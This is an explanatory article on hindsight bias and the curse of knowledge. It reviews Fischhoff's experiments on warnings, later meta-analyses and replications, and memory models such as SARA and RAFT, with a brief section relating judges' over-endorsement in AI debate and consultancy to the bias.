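# Hindsight bias and the curse of knowledge under explicit warnings

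## What hindsight bias and the curse of knowledge are, and how they are measured

Hindsight bias is the tendency of people who know an outcome or an answer to judge it more predictable than people who don't know it do. It is also called the "knew-it-all-along" effect. In *Hindsight Bias*, Roese and Vohs (2012) give the example of a voter who thinks in August 2008 that Barack Obama has a 60% chance of winning the presidency. After Obama wins in November, the voter puts the August chances at 80% or more. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff ran the first experiments on the bias in the 1970s. According to *Looking Backward and Forward on Hindsight Bias* (Bernstein, Aßfalg and colleagues, 2016), he was a graduate student when he read Paul Meehl's remark that clinicians have an exaggerated feeling of having known all along how their cases would turn out.

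The bias matters most where one person judges what another should have known. Roese and Vohs describe a case in which a patient sues a physician who missed a tumour on an X-ray that looks fine to the unaided eye. A second physician, who has a later X-ray on which the tumour is unmistakable, testifies that the first physician should have seen it on the earlier X-ray.

The curse of knowledge is the failure of a better-informed person to reproduce the judgment of a less-informed one. Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber (1989) introduced the term, which Robin Hogarth had suggested to them, in *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings*. They tested economists' usual assumption that a seller who knows more than a buyer can still work out what the buyer thinks.

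Hindsight bias and the curse of knowledge overlap heavily. Both start from outcome knowledge, which is knowing which event happened or which answer is correct. Hindsight bias usually concerns one's own earlier view, or the view one would have had, while the curse of knowledge concerns somebody else's. Researchers do not always keep to this distinction. Camerer and colleagues count Fischhoff's early hindsight experiments as evidence for the curse, and Bernstein and colleagues list the curse among other names for hindsight bias, since in both cases people find it hard to ignore privileged information when they reason from a naive point of view. One practical difference is that people may remember their own earlier view but have no such memory of a stranger's.

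### The two designs

The hypothetical design compares two groups, and no one answers the same question twice. The uninformed group gets a question with no answer marked and states how probable each answer is. The other group gets the same question with the correct answer marked and states the probability it would have given without the marking. Roese and Vohs describe a version in which everyone watches a football match but only one group sees how it ends.

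Fischhoff (1976), in *The Perceived Informativeness of Factual Information*, used two-choice general-knowledge questions from almanacs and encyclopedias, such as whether absinthe is a precious stone or a liqueur. He told the participants who saw the answers that their responses would help him gauge how difficult the questions seemed, which gave them little reason to show off. The design becomes a test of the curse of knowledge if the experimenter instead asks what a naive peer would say.

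In the memory design, a participant answers a question, learns the correct answer, and then tries to recall their first answer. In an example from Bernstein and colleagues, someone guesses that a standard piano has 50 keys, learns that it has 88, and later recalls having guessed 80. Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth used this design in 1975 with predictions about President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union. People who had thought it unlikely that Nixon would meet Chairman Mao later recalled having thought it likely.

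Ordinary forgetting also changes what people recall, so the memory design needs a control. For some participants, or for some questions, the procedure is the same except that participants never learn the correct answer. Recall errors in that condition should scatter in both directions. Hindsight bias appears as an extra drift towards the correct answer among people who have learned it.

Each design has a weakness. In the memory design, a participant who remembers the first answer perfectly shows no bias, however obvious the truth now seems. Fischhoff had this problem when he asked for recall straight after the first round, and the average probability for the correct answers rose only from .619 to .645. The effect was clearer when he put about an hour of unrelated tasks between the two rounds. The hypothetical design does not depend on forgetting, but its baseline comes from other people.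 It can therefore show that a group overestimates what it would have known, but it is much less informative about any single member.

Experimenters can add instructions to either design. A warning describes the bias or tells people to disregard what they know. An effort instruction only asks them to try harder. A consider-the-opposite instruction asks them to give reasons why another outcome or answer could have been true. Experimenters can instead obtain a blinded estimate, which is a judgment from a person or model that never received the information to be ignored.

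### The measure, worked on one question

For the hypothetical design the measure is a subtraction:

bias = (mean probability that people who know the true answer say they would have given it) − (mean probability that the uninformed group gives it)

A result of zero means that people who know the answer reproduce the uninformed view correctly on average. A positive result is hindsight bias.

One of Fischhoff's questions asked whether Aladdin was Persian or Chinese. The correct answer is Chinese, but most people believe he was Persian.

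| Group | Mean probability for Chinese (correct) | Mean probability for Persian |
|---|---|---|
| Uninformed, first round | .134 | .838 |
| Memory design, recalled after learning the answer | .247 | .793 |
| Hypothetical design, answer shown | .321 | .542 |

The bias in the hypothetical design is .321 − .134 = .187. The memory group's recalled figure is .113 above the same baseline, although that baseline combines the memory group's first answers with the control group's. The rows do not add up to one because different people rated each of the two answers.

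A figure of .321 means that these participants still expected to get the question wrong, so they were not claiming to have known the answer. But they underestimated how wrong they would have been, and therefore how much the answer had taught them.

The example needs some caution. The hypothetical group in this experiment held 25 people, and since only about half of them rated "Chinese", the .321 is an average over roughly a dozen responses. It is also an extreme case. Over all 25 questions the uninformed participants gave the correct answer a mean probability of .549 and the hypothetical group .645, a bias of about .10. For wrong answers the shift ran downwards and was about half as large. Easy questions leave almost no room for an effect: uninformed participants were already .986 sure about the number of dwarfs in the story of Snow White. (Readers who look the Aladdin question up elsewhere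 may find it reversed. Blank, Musch and Pohl (2007), in *Hindsight Bias*, give Persia as the correct answer, which contradicts Fischhoff's own report.)

Camerer and colleagues express the error as a proportion. Let I₀ be what the less informed person knows and I₁ what the better-informed person knows, where I₁ contains everything in I₀ and more. E(X|I₀) is then the best forecast of some quantity X from the smaller body of information. A better-informed person who has to predict that forecast should arrive at exactly E(X|I₀) and let the extra information go. Their model of what happens instead is

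predicted forecast = w · E(X|I₁) + (1 − w) · E(X|I₀)

With w = 0 there is no curse, and with w = 1 people act as if everyone knew what they know. The same calculation works for the Aladdin question if the known answer is treated as having a probability of 1. The distance from the uninformed view to certainty is 1 − .134 = .866, and the bias is .187, so w is about .22. Even on this question, the bias covered only about a fifth of the distance. The proportion is useful for comparing studies with different raw scales, such as probabilities and company earnings.

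### Three things under one name, and a fourth that is separate

Researchers long treated hindsight bias as a single phenomenon. Blank, Nestler and colleagues, in *How many hindsight biases are there?*, argue from studies of political elections that it has three partly independent components. Roese and Vohs adopt the same three and attach a phrase to each:

- Memory distortion ("I said it would happen") is a false recollection of one's own earlier judgment. Detecting it takes a record of that judgment, which is what the memory design provides.
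- Felt inevitability ("It had to happen") is a belief about the world. Researchers measure it by agreement with statements such as "Under the given circumstances, no different outcome was possible".
- Felt foreseeability ("I knew it would happen") is a belief about one's own powers of prediction. A typical statement has an investor agree that a stock's performance was easy to predict at the time of purchase.

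The components of hindsight bias can occur separately. After a bridge collapses because of a hidden crack, an engineer may think that the collapse was inevitable but that nobody could have foreseen it. Roese and Vohs arrange the components in levels, with foreseeability at the top and able to influence those below, but they call the evidence for this arrangement sparse. In the Aladdin data, the .247 reflects memory distortion, and the .321 is closest to foreseeability because it concerns what people think they would have known.

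Outcome bias means judging the quality of a decision by its result. Bernstein and colleagues list it as another name for hindsight bias, but the two can occur separately. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked 20 students to rate a physician's decision to operate on a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. The operation would relieve his pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients die from it. On a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct), the students gave the decision an average of 0.85 when the man survived and −0.05 when he died. Both versions stated the risk, so nobody had to estimate in hindsight how likely death had been, and the experiment therefore isolates outcome bias well. Every student rated both versions, and many said they had simply repeated an earlier rating, which probably made the difference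 smaller.

Hindsight bias and outcome bias can occur together in real cases. After a fatal operation, observers may think the death was more foreseeable than it was, which is hindsight bias, and may also think worse of the surgeon simply because the patient died, which is outcome bias. Blank, Diedenhofen and Musch (2015), in *Looking back on the London Olympics*, surveyed 282 people in Britain and Germany soon after the 2012 Games. Those who thought the Games had gone well approved more of the decision to award them to London. So did those who thought a good result was foreseeable, and neither effect seemed to work through the other. A survey of opinions after one event cannot show which belief caused which, but this one suggests that correcting for hindsight bias would leave some outcome bias.

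### Where the error lies

People are right to change their minds when they learn the answer. Someone who finds out that Aladdin is Chinese in the story should believe it from then on, and a physician who treats the patient today should use the newest X-ray. According to Roese and Vohs, whether using later knowledge is a mistake depends on the time a conclusion refers to. Such knowledge is useful for present beliefs and future plans, but it misleads people when they use it to assess what someone could have known before. In the notation above, a better-informed person should believe E(X|I₁), but it is an error to let that belief influence the estimate of E(X|I₀).

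An outcome can be legitimate evidence even for judgments about the past. Baron and Hershey point out that an observer who does not know what a decision-maker knew can learn something from the outcome, because accidents follow bad decisions more often than good ones. They call relying on the outcome a bias only when the observer already has all the information the decision-maker had.

The philosopher Brian Hedden goes further in *Hindsight Bias is not a Bias*, arguing that it can be rational to raise an estimate after learning the outcome. He imagines a juror who must judge how probable a derailment was on a dangerous stretch of railway, given the evidence at the time. She may have misread that evidence. If a train did derail, she has some reason to think that any misreading led her to underestimate the danger, and so to raise her estimate. *Only Fools Avoid Hindsight Bias*, an essay on the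 forum LessWrong, applies similar reasoning to people who are unsure what probability they used to hold. A commenter replies that a person who reports today's estimate as yesterday's is still mistaken about yesterday's estimate.

This argument is a good objection to loose uses of the term, and it is also relevant to Fischhoff's quiz. People who don't know the answer to a question usually find the true answer more likely than a false one. So someone who is told that an answer is true, and is unsure how likely uninformed people would think it, has a reason to guess higher. On a set with many trick questions, such as the one that contained Aladdin, that reasonable guess will be too high. But Fischhoff had earlier found the same overestimation on 19 of 25 questions in a set with few very deceptive questions, so trick questions cannot explain all of it. And whatever the reasons for an individual's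 guess, the uninformed group's average is measured, and a court or an auditor who needs that figure and gets a higher one has been misled.

### Debate, consultancy and proposer-critic debate

A related situation arises when people supervise AI systems on questions whose answers they cannot easily check. In debate, one proposed method, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and can attack each other's arguments. A judge, who may be a person or another AI model, reads the exchange and decides which answer is right. The hope is that a false claim that sounds convincing by itself will fail once an opponent has a reason to expose its weak point.

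In consultancy, a single AI system argues for one answer, which may be wrong, and the judge decides without hearing an opponent. Researchers compare it with debate to find out how much the opposition contributes. In a proposer-critic debate, one system proposes an answer, another agrees or disagrees with it, and the judge decides whether to accept it.

A judge who accepts wrong proposals as correct is over-endorsing. The false positive rate measures this as the share of wrong proposals that the judge accepts, so a judge who accepts 30 out of 100 wrong proposals has a rate of .30. Overall accuracy can hide over-endorsing. If 80 of every 100 proposals are right, a judge who accepts everything is 80% accurate but has a false positive rate of 1.

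Over-endorsement is not hindsight bias by definition. Fischhoff's participants knew that the marked answer was true and had to answer as if they did not know it, whereas a judge in a debate sees an answer that may be false and has to decide whether to believe it. To find out whether merely seeing the proposed answer makes the evidence for it look stronger, a researcher would need a second group of judges who weigh the same evidence without having seen that answer, like the uninformed group in the hypothetical design.

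## What happens when people are warned to ignore the answer

Experimenters sometimes warn participants only to answer as if they did not know the outcome, an instruction the hypothetical design requires anyway. In a fuller warning, they also describe hindsight bias and ask participants to avoid it. Fischhoff tried the simpler warning first, with short accounts of real events, and then the fuller one, with quiz questions.

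### Real events with a reported outcome

Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, published in 1975 and reprinted in 2003, covers three experiments with students at two Israeli universities. Experiment 1 measured the effect of knowing an outcome without telling people to ignore it. The students read a passage of about 150 words on an event they were unlikely to know. One passage described a British campaign against the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in November 1814. The Gurkhas had only about 12,000 men, but they were brave and the mountains suited their raiding tactics, and the British officers became cautious only after several sharp defeats. The other passages concerned a near-riot in Atlanta in 1967 and two people in psychotherapy.

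Each passage had four possible outcomes. For the campaign, these were a British victory, a Gurkha victory, and a stalemate with or without a peace settlement. Fischhoff randomly assigned the readers of each passage to five groups. One group read the passage alone. The other four read it with a final sentence that reported a different outcome to each group as the true one, so three of them read something false. All the readers then estimated how probable each outcome had been given the passage, with the four probabilities adding up to 100%.

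| Outcome of the Gurkha campaign | Mean probability, no outcome reported | Mean probability, this outcome reported |
|---|---|---|
| British victory (what happened) | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate, no peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

These figures come from students who took the test in English. Fischhoff ran six versions of the experiment, giving 24 such comparisons, and the reported outcome gained probability in all of them. The gain ranged from 3.6 to 23.4 percentage points and averaged 10.8. Both true and false outcomes gained, so the effect cannot come from informed readers being better at spotting hidden signs of the real outcome in the passage.

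Fischhoff also calculated the change in odds. The odds of a British victory rose from about 0.5 to 1 without the report to about 1.3 to 1 with it, and across all 24 outcomes a report roughly doubled the odds. Reports of unlikely outcomes had the most influence. Only 2.1% of the students who read a report gave the reported outcome a probability of 100%.

The reported outcome also changed which facts seemed to matter. Students rated each fact in the passage on a seven-point scale for its relevance to the outcome. In a group tested in Hebrew, the average rating for the officers' late caution was 4.28 among students who had read no outcome, 5.78 among those who had read of a British victory and 4.11 among those who had read of a Gurkha victory. In the two versions where Fischhoff asked students what they had relied on, those who had read an outcome said they had relied less on the passage and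 more on outside knowledge.

Experiment 1 shows that knowing an outcome changes people's judgments. That change is not in itself an error, since an outcome can be legitimate evidence about the past. Experiment 2 tested whether people can undo the change when asked.

Fischhoff gave the same passages and reports to 80 students from an introductory statistics class and asked them to answer "as you would have had you not known what happened". In 13 of 16 cases, they still gave the reported outcome a higher probability than did the Experiment 1 students who had read no outcome, by an average of 9.2 points. The effect in Experiment 1 was 10.8 points, so the instruction reduced it by about 15%, which was not statistically significant. The students' full sets of probabilities were also closer to those of people who were free to use the outcome (a median difference of 3.7 points) than to those of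 people who had never heard it (6.4 points). They also failed to ignore the outcome when rating relevance. Students who were supposed to ignore a British victory believed they would have seen the importance of the officers' caution without being told who won.

In Experiment 2, the average gain for the Gurkha campaign was only about one point. Students told that the British had won gave that outcome a 29.8% probability, against 29.4% from uninformed students. The gain for the other three passages averaged almost 12 points. The only explanation Fischhoff could think of for the difference was sampling error. That is plausible, since only 15 to 21 students read each version of a passage, but it also means that no single passage in this experiment is good evidence by itself.

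Experiment 3 tested the curse of knowledge. Fischhoff told 94 students from another statistics class that students elsewhere had judged the same passages without learning the outcome, and asked them to guess those students' answers. Only some of the 94 read a reported outcome. Those who did guessed higher probabilities for it than those who did not in 14 of 16 cases, by an average of 8.7 points. This comparison is more secure than the one in Experiment 2 because both groups came from the same class and did the same task.

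### Quiz questions and a full warning

The Israeli students knew their task, but nobody had told them that people usually do it badly. Fischhoff gave participants that information in his general-knowledge experiments, which he reported in 1976 and published in a journal in 1977.

In the first of two initial experiments without a warning, Fischhoff compared how 120 volunteers misremembered their own answers. Among those who never learned the correct answers, the mistakes were roughly balanced. In 46 cases people had chosen the right answer but remembered choosing the wrong one, and in 40 cases the reverse. Among those who had learned the correct answers, 52 of 79 mistakes involved remembering a wrong choice as the right one.

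The second experiment had 93 volunteers, a delay of about an hour and more deceptive questions. People who had learned the answers recalled 53% of their original probabilities exactly, against 66% for those who had not. When they misremembered a probability, it shifted towards the correct answer 72% of the time. The upward shift averaged .178 when the original probability was below .50 and .002 when it was higher. In the hypothetical design, Fischhoff counted how many of each person's 25 responses fell on the biased side of the uninformed group's average. The count averaged 16.3 but ranged from 9 to 23, so not everyone showed the group's bias.

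The third experiment tested the warning. Fischhoff recruited 109 paid volunteers through the student paper at the University of Oregon. They first answered 75 ordinary questions, then 27 more in the hypothetical design, with the correct answer circled. One group received no further instruction. Another received an effort instruction, which stressed that their responses were extremely important and asked them to pay as much attention as they could.

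The remaining group received a real warning, and a thorough one:

- Fischhoff told them that earlier participants had exaggerated how much they would have known, and gave the error a name, the "I-knew-it-all-along" effect.
- He worked through an example with figures. On a question about the biological term "adaptive radiation", uninformed people had given the correct answer a probability of .50, while people who knew it believed they would have given it about .60.
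- He explained that people who know the right answer find it hard to imagine how they could ever have believed the wrong one.
- He asked them to "please do everything you can to avoid this bias". In particular, they should recall any reasons they might have had for the wrong answer and think about how it could have fitted in with what they knew.
- He cautioned them not to "overcorrect and sell yourself short".

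Fischhoff's names for the groups are easy to misread. The "hypothetical-warning" group was told to try harder, while the "hypothetical-debiasing" group learned about the bias. The result for the "warning" group therefore doesn't show what happens when people know about the bias.

| Group | People | Correct answers: mean probability | Difference from uninformed | Wrong answers: mean probability | Difference from uninformed |
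|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformed (from the second experiment) | 68 | .526 | | .479 | |
| Answer shown, no further instruction | 39 | .622 | +.096 | .396 | −.083 |
| Answer shown, effort instruction | 34 | .618 | +.092 | .407 | −.072 |
| Answer shown, bias described | 36 | .631 | +.105 | .403 | −.076 |

People who knew about the bias showed slightly more of it on correct answers than people who did not, and slightly less on wrong answers. Both differences are under one percentage point. In the notation of Camerer and colleagues, w is the share of the distance from the uninformed view to certainty that estimates move. It was about .20 without a warning and .22 with one.

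Question by question, the average responses for correct answers in the group that learned about the bias correlated .957 with those of people who had seen the answers without extra instruction. Fischhoff fitted a line to each group's averages. When uninformed people gave a correct answer .20, the lines put both of these groups at about .39. The effort instruction may have reduced the bias on hard questions, because the line for that group gives .32 at the same point. But that line also gives a larger bias than the others on easy questions, and Fischhoff concluded that the instruction had little effect.

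### How good a test it was

Fischhoff let the 109 volunteers join whichever group met at the date and time they preferred, instead of assigning them at random. He ran the group with the full warning last so that the other groups would not hear about the bias. If people who chose later sessions differed from those who chose earlier ones, the difference could have hidden an effect of the warning.

The uninformed averages came from different people in the preceding experiment, so the size of the bias in each group is less certain. The comparison between warned and unwarned people is less affected, since an error in the shared baseline would affect both equally. The unwarned group also closely reproduced the earlier result, averaging .637 for correct answers on the 25 questions the two experiments shared, compared with .644 before.

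The caution against overcorrecting is a more serious problem. Fischhoff asked people to lower their estimates and, a few lines later, not to lower them too far. The caution might have led someone who would have made a large correction to make a small one or none. Without it, the warning might have worked better, or it might have made people claim to know less than they would have known without being told the answer. This experiment cannot show which.

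Fischhoff's groups, of 36 and 39 people, were also small for a study that found no difference. If the bias is 0.4 standard deviations, about its average in the literature, and a warning halves it, warned and unwarned people would differ by 0.2 standard deviations. An experimenter would need around 400 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Averaging each person's responses over 27 questions reduces the noise, and so the number of people required, but Fischhoff gave no margin of error for the difference between the groups. We can be much more confident that the warning didn't abolish the bias than that it didn't reduce it by a quarter.

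He did find one sign of an effect when he searched the data afterwards. For wrong answers, the warning seemed to reduce the bias most where it had been largest, with a correlation of .635 between the original bias and the reduction. This is weak evidence because the reduction is the original bias minus the bias after the warning. Both variables therefore include the original bias, and random noise in it would produce a positive correlation even if the warning did nothing.

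The worked example showed people an error of .10 on correct answers, close to the unwarned group's bias of .096. If the warned group had taken .10 off every correct answer, their average would have been almost exactly right. The correction would not have suited each question, since easy questions produce almost no bias and deceptive ones, such as the Aladdin question, produce a lot. But the warned group had been given both the direction of the error and its usual size, and as a group they made no correction on correct answers. Fischhoff also thought vanity was an unlikely explanation, because he had openly challenged these people not to claim too much.

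A warning can work only if the experimenter understands the cause of the bias and conveys it, and the participants can use what they hear. Fischhoff could not tell from the warning's failure alone which of these conditions was missing. He suspected the last, because he thought the right answer was too important for people to ignore.

### Later warnings, practice and changes of wording

Other psychologists continued to test warnings. In their overview of the field, Blank, Musch and Pohl describe the results as "only limited success" and cite a 1978 experiment by Gordon Wood and a 1996 experiment by Rüdiger Pohl and Wolfgang Hell. In *No Reduction in Hindsight Bias after Complete Information and Repeated Testing*, Pohl and Hell report that practice did not help either. Fischhoff had given his participants only one session, which left open the possibility that people who have heard about the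 bias need a few attempts before they can apply the knowledge.

Some changes of wording other than warnings have affected the bias. Hasher, Attig and Alba (1981), in *I knew it all along*, gave people the answers to questions and then tried to discredit those answers. In the first experiment this failed, and people showed the usual bias when recalling what they had originally thought. In the second experiment the discrediting instructions worked and disrupted the bias. Hasher and colleagues concluded that people do not automatically absorb feedback, which contradicts Fischhoff's explanation. Blank, Musch and Pohl accept the result but note that it is limited to rather artificial trivia questions.

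Discrediting an answer differs from warning people to ignore it. Fischhoff's warned participants still believed, correctly, that the circled answers were true, whereas Hasher and colleagues gave people a reason to stop believing the answer. In most situations where hindsight bias matters, nobody can honestly do this because the known outcome is real, such as a patient's tumour or a bridge collapse.

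Even when information really is false, a plain correction may not be enough. Fischhoff discusses a 1975 study in which Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and Michael Hubbard gave participants invented feedback on how well they had distinguished genuine suicide notes from fakes. After the experimenters revealed this in a standard debriefing, participants still believed what the feedback had implied about their ability. A longer debriefing that also discussed why such impressions persist and how to weaken them largely removed the belief. This suggests that explaining an error can sometimes help people correct it, though a much briefer written explanation had not helped Fischhoff's own participants.

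How an experimenter words the question may also matter. In *The Illusory-Knowledge Effect* (1996), Begg, Robertson and colleagues ran six experiments in which nearly 1,000 people studied factual statements and then took a general-knowledge test. When told to write down only the answers they would have recalled without studying, people wrote about 20% too many. Taken alone, this suggests that people mistake recently learned answers for earlier knowledge, though Begg and colleagues qualify that conclusion with a second group, who received a different, "learned-it" instruction. The finding does not apply directly to Fischhoff's quiz, because Begg and colleagues counted answers that people produced from memory, whereas Fischhoff asked for the probability of an answer in front of them.

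### What the meta-analyses add

Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991) combined the results of 122 studies in a meta-analysis, *The hindsight bias*. They found an average correlation of r = .17, which they called small, between knowing the outcome and giving a higher estimate. They also found that almanac questions of the kind Fischhoff used can produce an unusually large effect, and that the effect depends on how familiar people are with the task.

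In *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004) combined 252 effects from 95 studies, 12 of them unpublished, and found an average of d = .39 (95% confidence interval .36 to .42). Here d is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation. If responses are normally distributed, a d of .39 means that about 65% of informed people give an estimate above the uninformed average, compared with 50% if there were no bias. The older result, r = .17, is only slightly smaller, since it corresponds to a d of about .35 when the groups are equal in size.

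Guilbault and colleagues compared studies in which experimenters tried to increase hindsight bias, tried to reduce it, or did neither. Studies that tried to increase the bias found larger effects than those that did neither, but studies that tried to reduce it did not find smaller effects. Their analysis fits with Fischhoff's result and draws on far more data.

This comparison is still not a test of warnings. "Manipulations to reduce hindsight bias" is a broad category that can include very different methods, and its average can hide one that works among several that don't. It also compares different studies, with different questions and participants. Researchers may be more likely to try a remedy on material that produces a strong bias, so a remedy could work and its studies could still show an average-sized effect. Guilbault and colleagues found that the size of the effect does vary with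 the material, with almanac questions producing larger effects than real events or case histories, and neutral outcomes producing larger effects than good or bad ones.

### Replications of the 1975 experiments

A warning's failure to reduce hindsight bias is only meaningful if the bias itself is reliable. In *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, Chen and colleagues (2021) closely repeated Fischhoff's Experiment 2, in which people are told to answer as if they did not know the outcome, with 890 participants. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, gives their average effect as d = 0.60. This is one and a half times the average in the 2004 meta-analysis, and people showed it despite the instruction. In a second study with 608 people, Chen and colleagues repeated an experiment by Paul Slovic and Fischhoff on prospective judgments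 and found an average d of 0.40, according to FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises*.

Seda and colleagues (2025), a Brazilian team, got a different result in *Hindsight Bias: A Preregistered Replication Study Of Fischhoff (1975)*. Among the 431 people in Experiment 2, they found no significant difference between those who knew the outcome and those who did not. When they pooled all their comparisons, they found a small effect of d = 0.12. The confidence interval they report, 0.07 to 0.37, is oddly lopsided around 0.12 and may contain a typing error. They conclude that Fischhoff's experiment replicates poorly.

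FORRT counts two failures and one success for the 1975 study, but this probably makes the record look worse than it is, because the two failures may describe the same data. Pinto (2024), like Seda and colleagues, combines a replication of Fischhoff with measures of depressive symptoms, and the wording of the two is very close. If the data are the same, there is one success with 890 people and one failure with 431. Given the many other studies in the two meta-analyses, hindsight bias probably exists, but its size in this task may depend heavily on the participants, the translation or the passages. Fischhoff's own results for the Gurkha campaign varied between experiments.

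The disagreement also makes the effect of the instruction harder to estimate. Experiment 2 has no group that learns the outcome without being told to ignore it. If such an experiment finds a bias, as Chen and colleagues did, the instruction did not eliminate it, but nobody can tell how much larger the bias would otherwise have been. If it finds none, either the outcome never influenced people's judgments or it did and they managed to set it aside. Fischhoff could distinguish between these explanations only by comparing the results with his first experiment, which used different students.

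### How strong a claim the evidence allows

The evidence does not rule out a small effect of warnings. Fischhoff's estimate for the full warning is close to zero, but it comes from 36 people who were not randomly assigned and who were also cautioned against overcorrecting. His simpler instruction to ignore the outcome was associated with a reduction in bias of about 15%, which may or may not have been real. Blank, Musch and Pohl describe limited success, and the comparison by Guilbault and colleagues is too coarse to exclude a modest benefit from one type of warning.

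The evidence better supports a more limited claim, that a warning leaves most of the bias in place when people still believe the answer. Fischhoff found this with accounts of real events and with quiz questions, in judgments about oneself and about others. Pohl and Hell found no improvement with practice, and Chen and colleagues found a sizeable bias among people asked to answer as if they didn't know the answer. The evidence is strongest for trivia questions, where the bias is unusually large.

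Whether the effect of a warning depends on its wording is still an open question. Hasher and colleagues show that instructions can change the result, but their instructions worked by making people stop trusting the answer. Begg and colleagues varied the instructions for a memory test. Neither study compared a good description of the bias with a poor one. That comparison would take several hundred people per group, assigned at random to see no answer, the answer alone, or the answer with one of several warnings. At least one warning would need to leave out any advice against overcorrecting.

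## Why people cannot set the answer aside

Whether a warning can help depends on how learning the answer has changed a person's knowledge. Psychologists have several theories about this change, and Blank, Musch and Pohl think that no single one covers every form of hindsight bias, probably because several processes produce it. In most of these theories, people often cannot remember their old view, so they rebuild it from what they know now.

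An example makes the theories easier to compare. Hertwig, Fanselow and Hoffrage (2003), in *Hindsight bias: How knowledge and heuristics affect our reconstruction of the past*, describe two German colleagues who bet on the 2000 US presidential election a couple of months before it took place. Peter picked Al Gore and Michael picked George W. Bush. The Supreme Court ruling that settled the contest for Bush came five weeks after election day, and Peter forgot about the bet. When the subject came up again, he recalled having picked Bush. Hertwig and colleagues use the story to explain one model, but it fits the others as well.

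### The answer merges with older knowledge

Fischhoff thought that people integrate an answer with everything else they know about a subject as soon as they hear it. Before the election, Peter knows some facts about the candidates and has a sense of how much each one matters. When he learns that Bush has won, that sense changes. Gore's wooden manner now seems important, and his experience as vice president less so. Peter does not notice the change, because it takes no effort. When he later tries to say what he thought in the summer, he weighs the same facts in the new way, which makes a Bush win seem likely.

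Arnold and Lindsay, in *I remember/know/guess that I knew it all along!*, describe a strong version of this idea, in which the new information destroys the original state of knowledge. A warning could then do very little. It might convince Peter that his view had changed, but he couldn't recover the old one because nothing of it would be left.

The strong version fits the failure of Fischhoff's warnings, but other findings count against it. Hasher and colleagues removed the bias by discrediting the answer, which should be impossible if the answer had destroyed people's earlier views. Wolfgang Hell and colleagues, cited by Bernstein and colleagues, found less bias when people tried to recall their original answers a week after learning the truth than when they tried immediately. The bias would not shrink over a week if the original answers had been erased. Hell and colleagues proposed that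 the original answer and the correct one both stay in memory, and that the bias depends on their relative strength. In line with this, Gordon Wood found more bias when participants received the correct answer three times instead of once.

Integration may also take some effort. Calvillo found less bias among people who rehearsed four consonants while they received the answer. Nestler, Blank and von Collani had people rehearse a number, and found hindsight bias when it had two digits but not when it had eight. As Bernstein and colleagues point out, participants in these experiments were also rehearsing when they tried to recall their first answers. The extra work may have interfered with recall rather than with integration.

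### The answer changes which memories come to mind

SARA (Selective Activation and Reconstructive Anchoring) is a computer model of how people estimate numbers and later try to recall their estimates. Pohl and Eisenhauer (1997) presented an early version in *SARA*. To apply the model to Peter's bet, suppose he had put Bush's chances at 40%.

In this model, Peter's memory holds many pieces of information, such as a poll, a campaign speech and the results of earlier elections. To make an estimate, he draws a sample of them into working memory and bases his figure on that sample. He is most likely to draw the pieces most closely associated with whatever he is thinking about. Learning that Bush won can strengthen the associations of pieces that fit a Bush victory, or the victory itself can act as a reminder when Peter searches his memory again. In either case, his new sample contains more that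 favours Bush, and he concludes that he must have said 60%.

Every reason in the new sample may be accurate. The distortion lies in which reasons came to mind, so if a warning leads Peter to check them one by one, he will find nothing wrong. A warning could help only if it led him to look for different reasons, such as reasons to expect a Gore victory. This strategy is called considering the opposite. Fischhoff's full warning did recommend it, but as general advice before a long series of questions.

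Some evidence shows this kind of selection directly. Roese and Vohs describe a 2005 study in which Louie told people that a company's stock had risen or fallen and recorded their spontaneous thoughts about it. The thoughts mostly fitted whichever result they had heard. Roese and Vohs also describe a study by Carli in which participants read about a romantic encounter. A week later, those who had read that it ended in rape misremembered details in ways that fitted this ending, which selection alone cannot explain.

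### The answer fills gaps in the evidence

RAFT, or Reconstruction After Feedback with Take the Best, allows the evidence itself to change. Hertwig and colleagues apply it to choices between two options. Take the Best is a rule of thumb for making such choices. A person considers the most reliable clue first and, if it favours one option, chooses that option. Otherwise, the person moves on to the next clue.

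The table lists Peter's clues from the one he trusts most to the one he trusts least. A plus means the clue favours the candidate, a minus means it does not, and a question mark means Peter does not know.

| Clue | Gore, before the result | Bush, before the result | Gore, after the result | Bush, after the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promises economic prosperity | ? | ? | ? | ? |
| Has charisma | − | ? | − | + |
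| Is a president seeking re-election | − | − | − | − |
| Belongs to the party in power | + | − | + | − |

Before the election, Peter knows nothing useful about the first clue. He knows that people find Gore dull but has no view of Bush's charisma, so the second clue does not help him choose. Neither candidate is the sitting president. Only the last clue favors one candidate, Gore, so Peter picks him.

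After the election, Peter cannot remember his choice and works through the clues again. If charismatic candidates tend to win, a winner is probably charismatic, so his mind has used the result to fill in the missing entry for Bush's charisma. Charisma, the second clue, now favours Bush, so Peter stops there and concludes that he picked Bush. He applies the same rule as before, and the election result is not itself one of his clues.

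RAFT does not predict which gaps people will fill, but it can predict what they will recall if researchers first ask what they now believe about each clue. Hertwig and Hoffrage ran an early test of this in *Cognitive Reconstruction in Hindsight*. They taught participants some of the saturated fat, calorie and protein values of 36 foods, then asked which of two foods contained more cholesterol. In a second session, participants learned the cholesterol values and tried to recall both their choices and the facts they had studied. RAFT correctly predicted whether a choice would shift towards the answer, shift away from it or stay the same in 82% of cases. It was right in 87% of cases for a control group that never learned the cholesterol values, which means that much of its accuracy has nothing to do with hindsight.

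Two later studies by Hoffrage, Hertwig and Gigerenzer provide better evidence. When participants learned the correct answer, more of their remembered clues shifted towards it than away from it. Without the answer, shifts in the two directions were equally common. The model correctly predicted 83.5% of outcomes in one study and 69.5% in the other. These figures still depend on participants' reports of the clues, and participants may have adjusted those reports to fit the choice they thought they had made.

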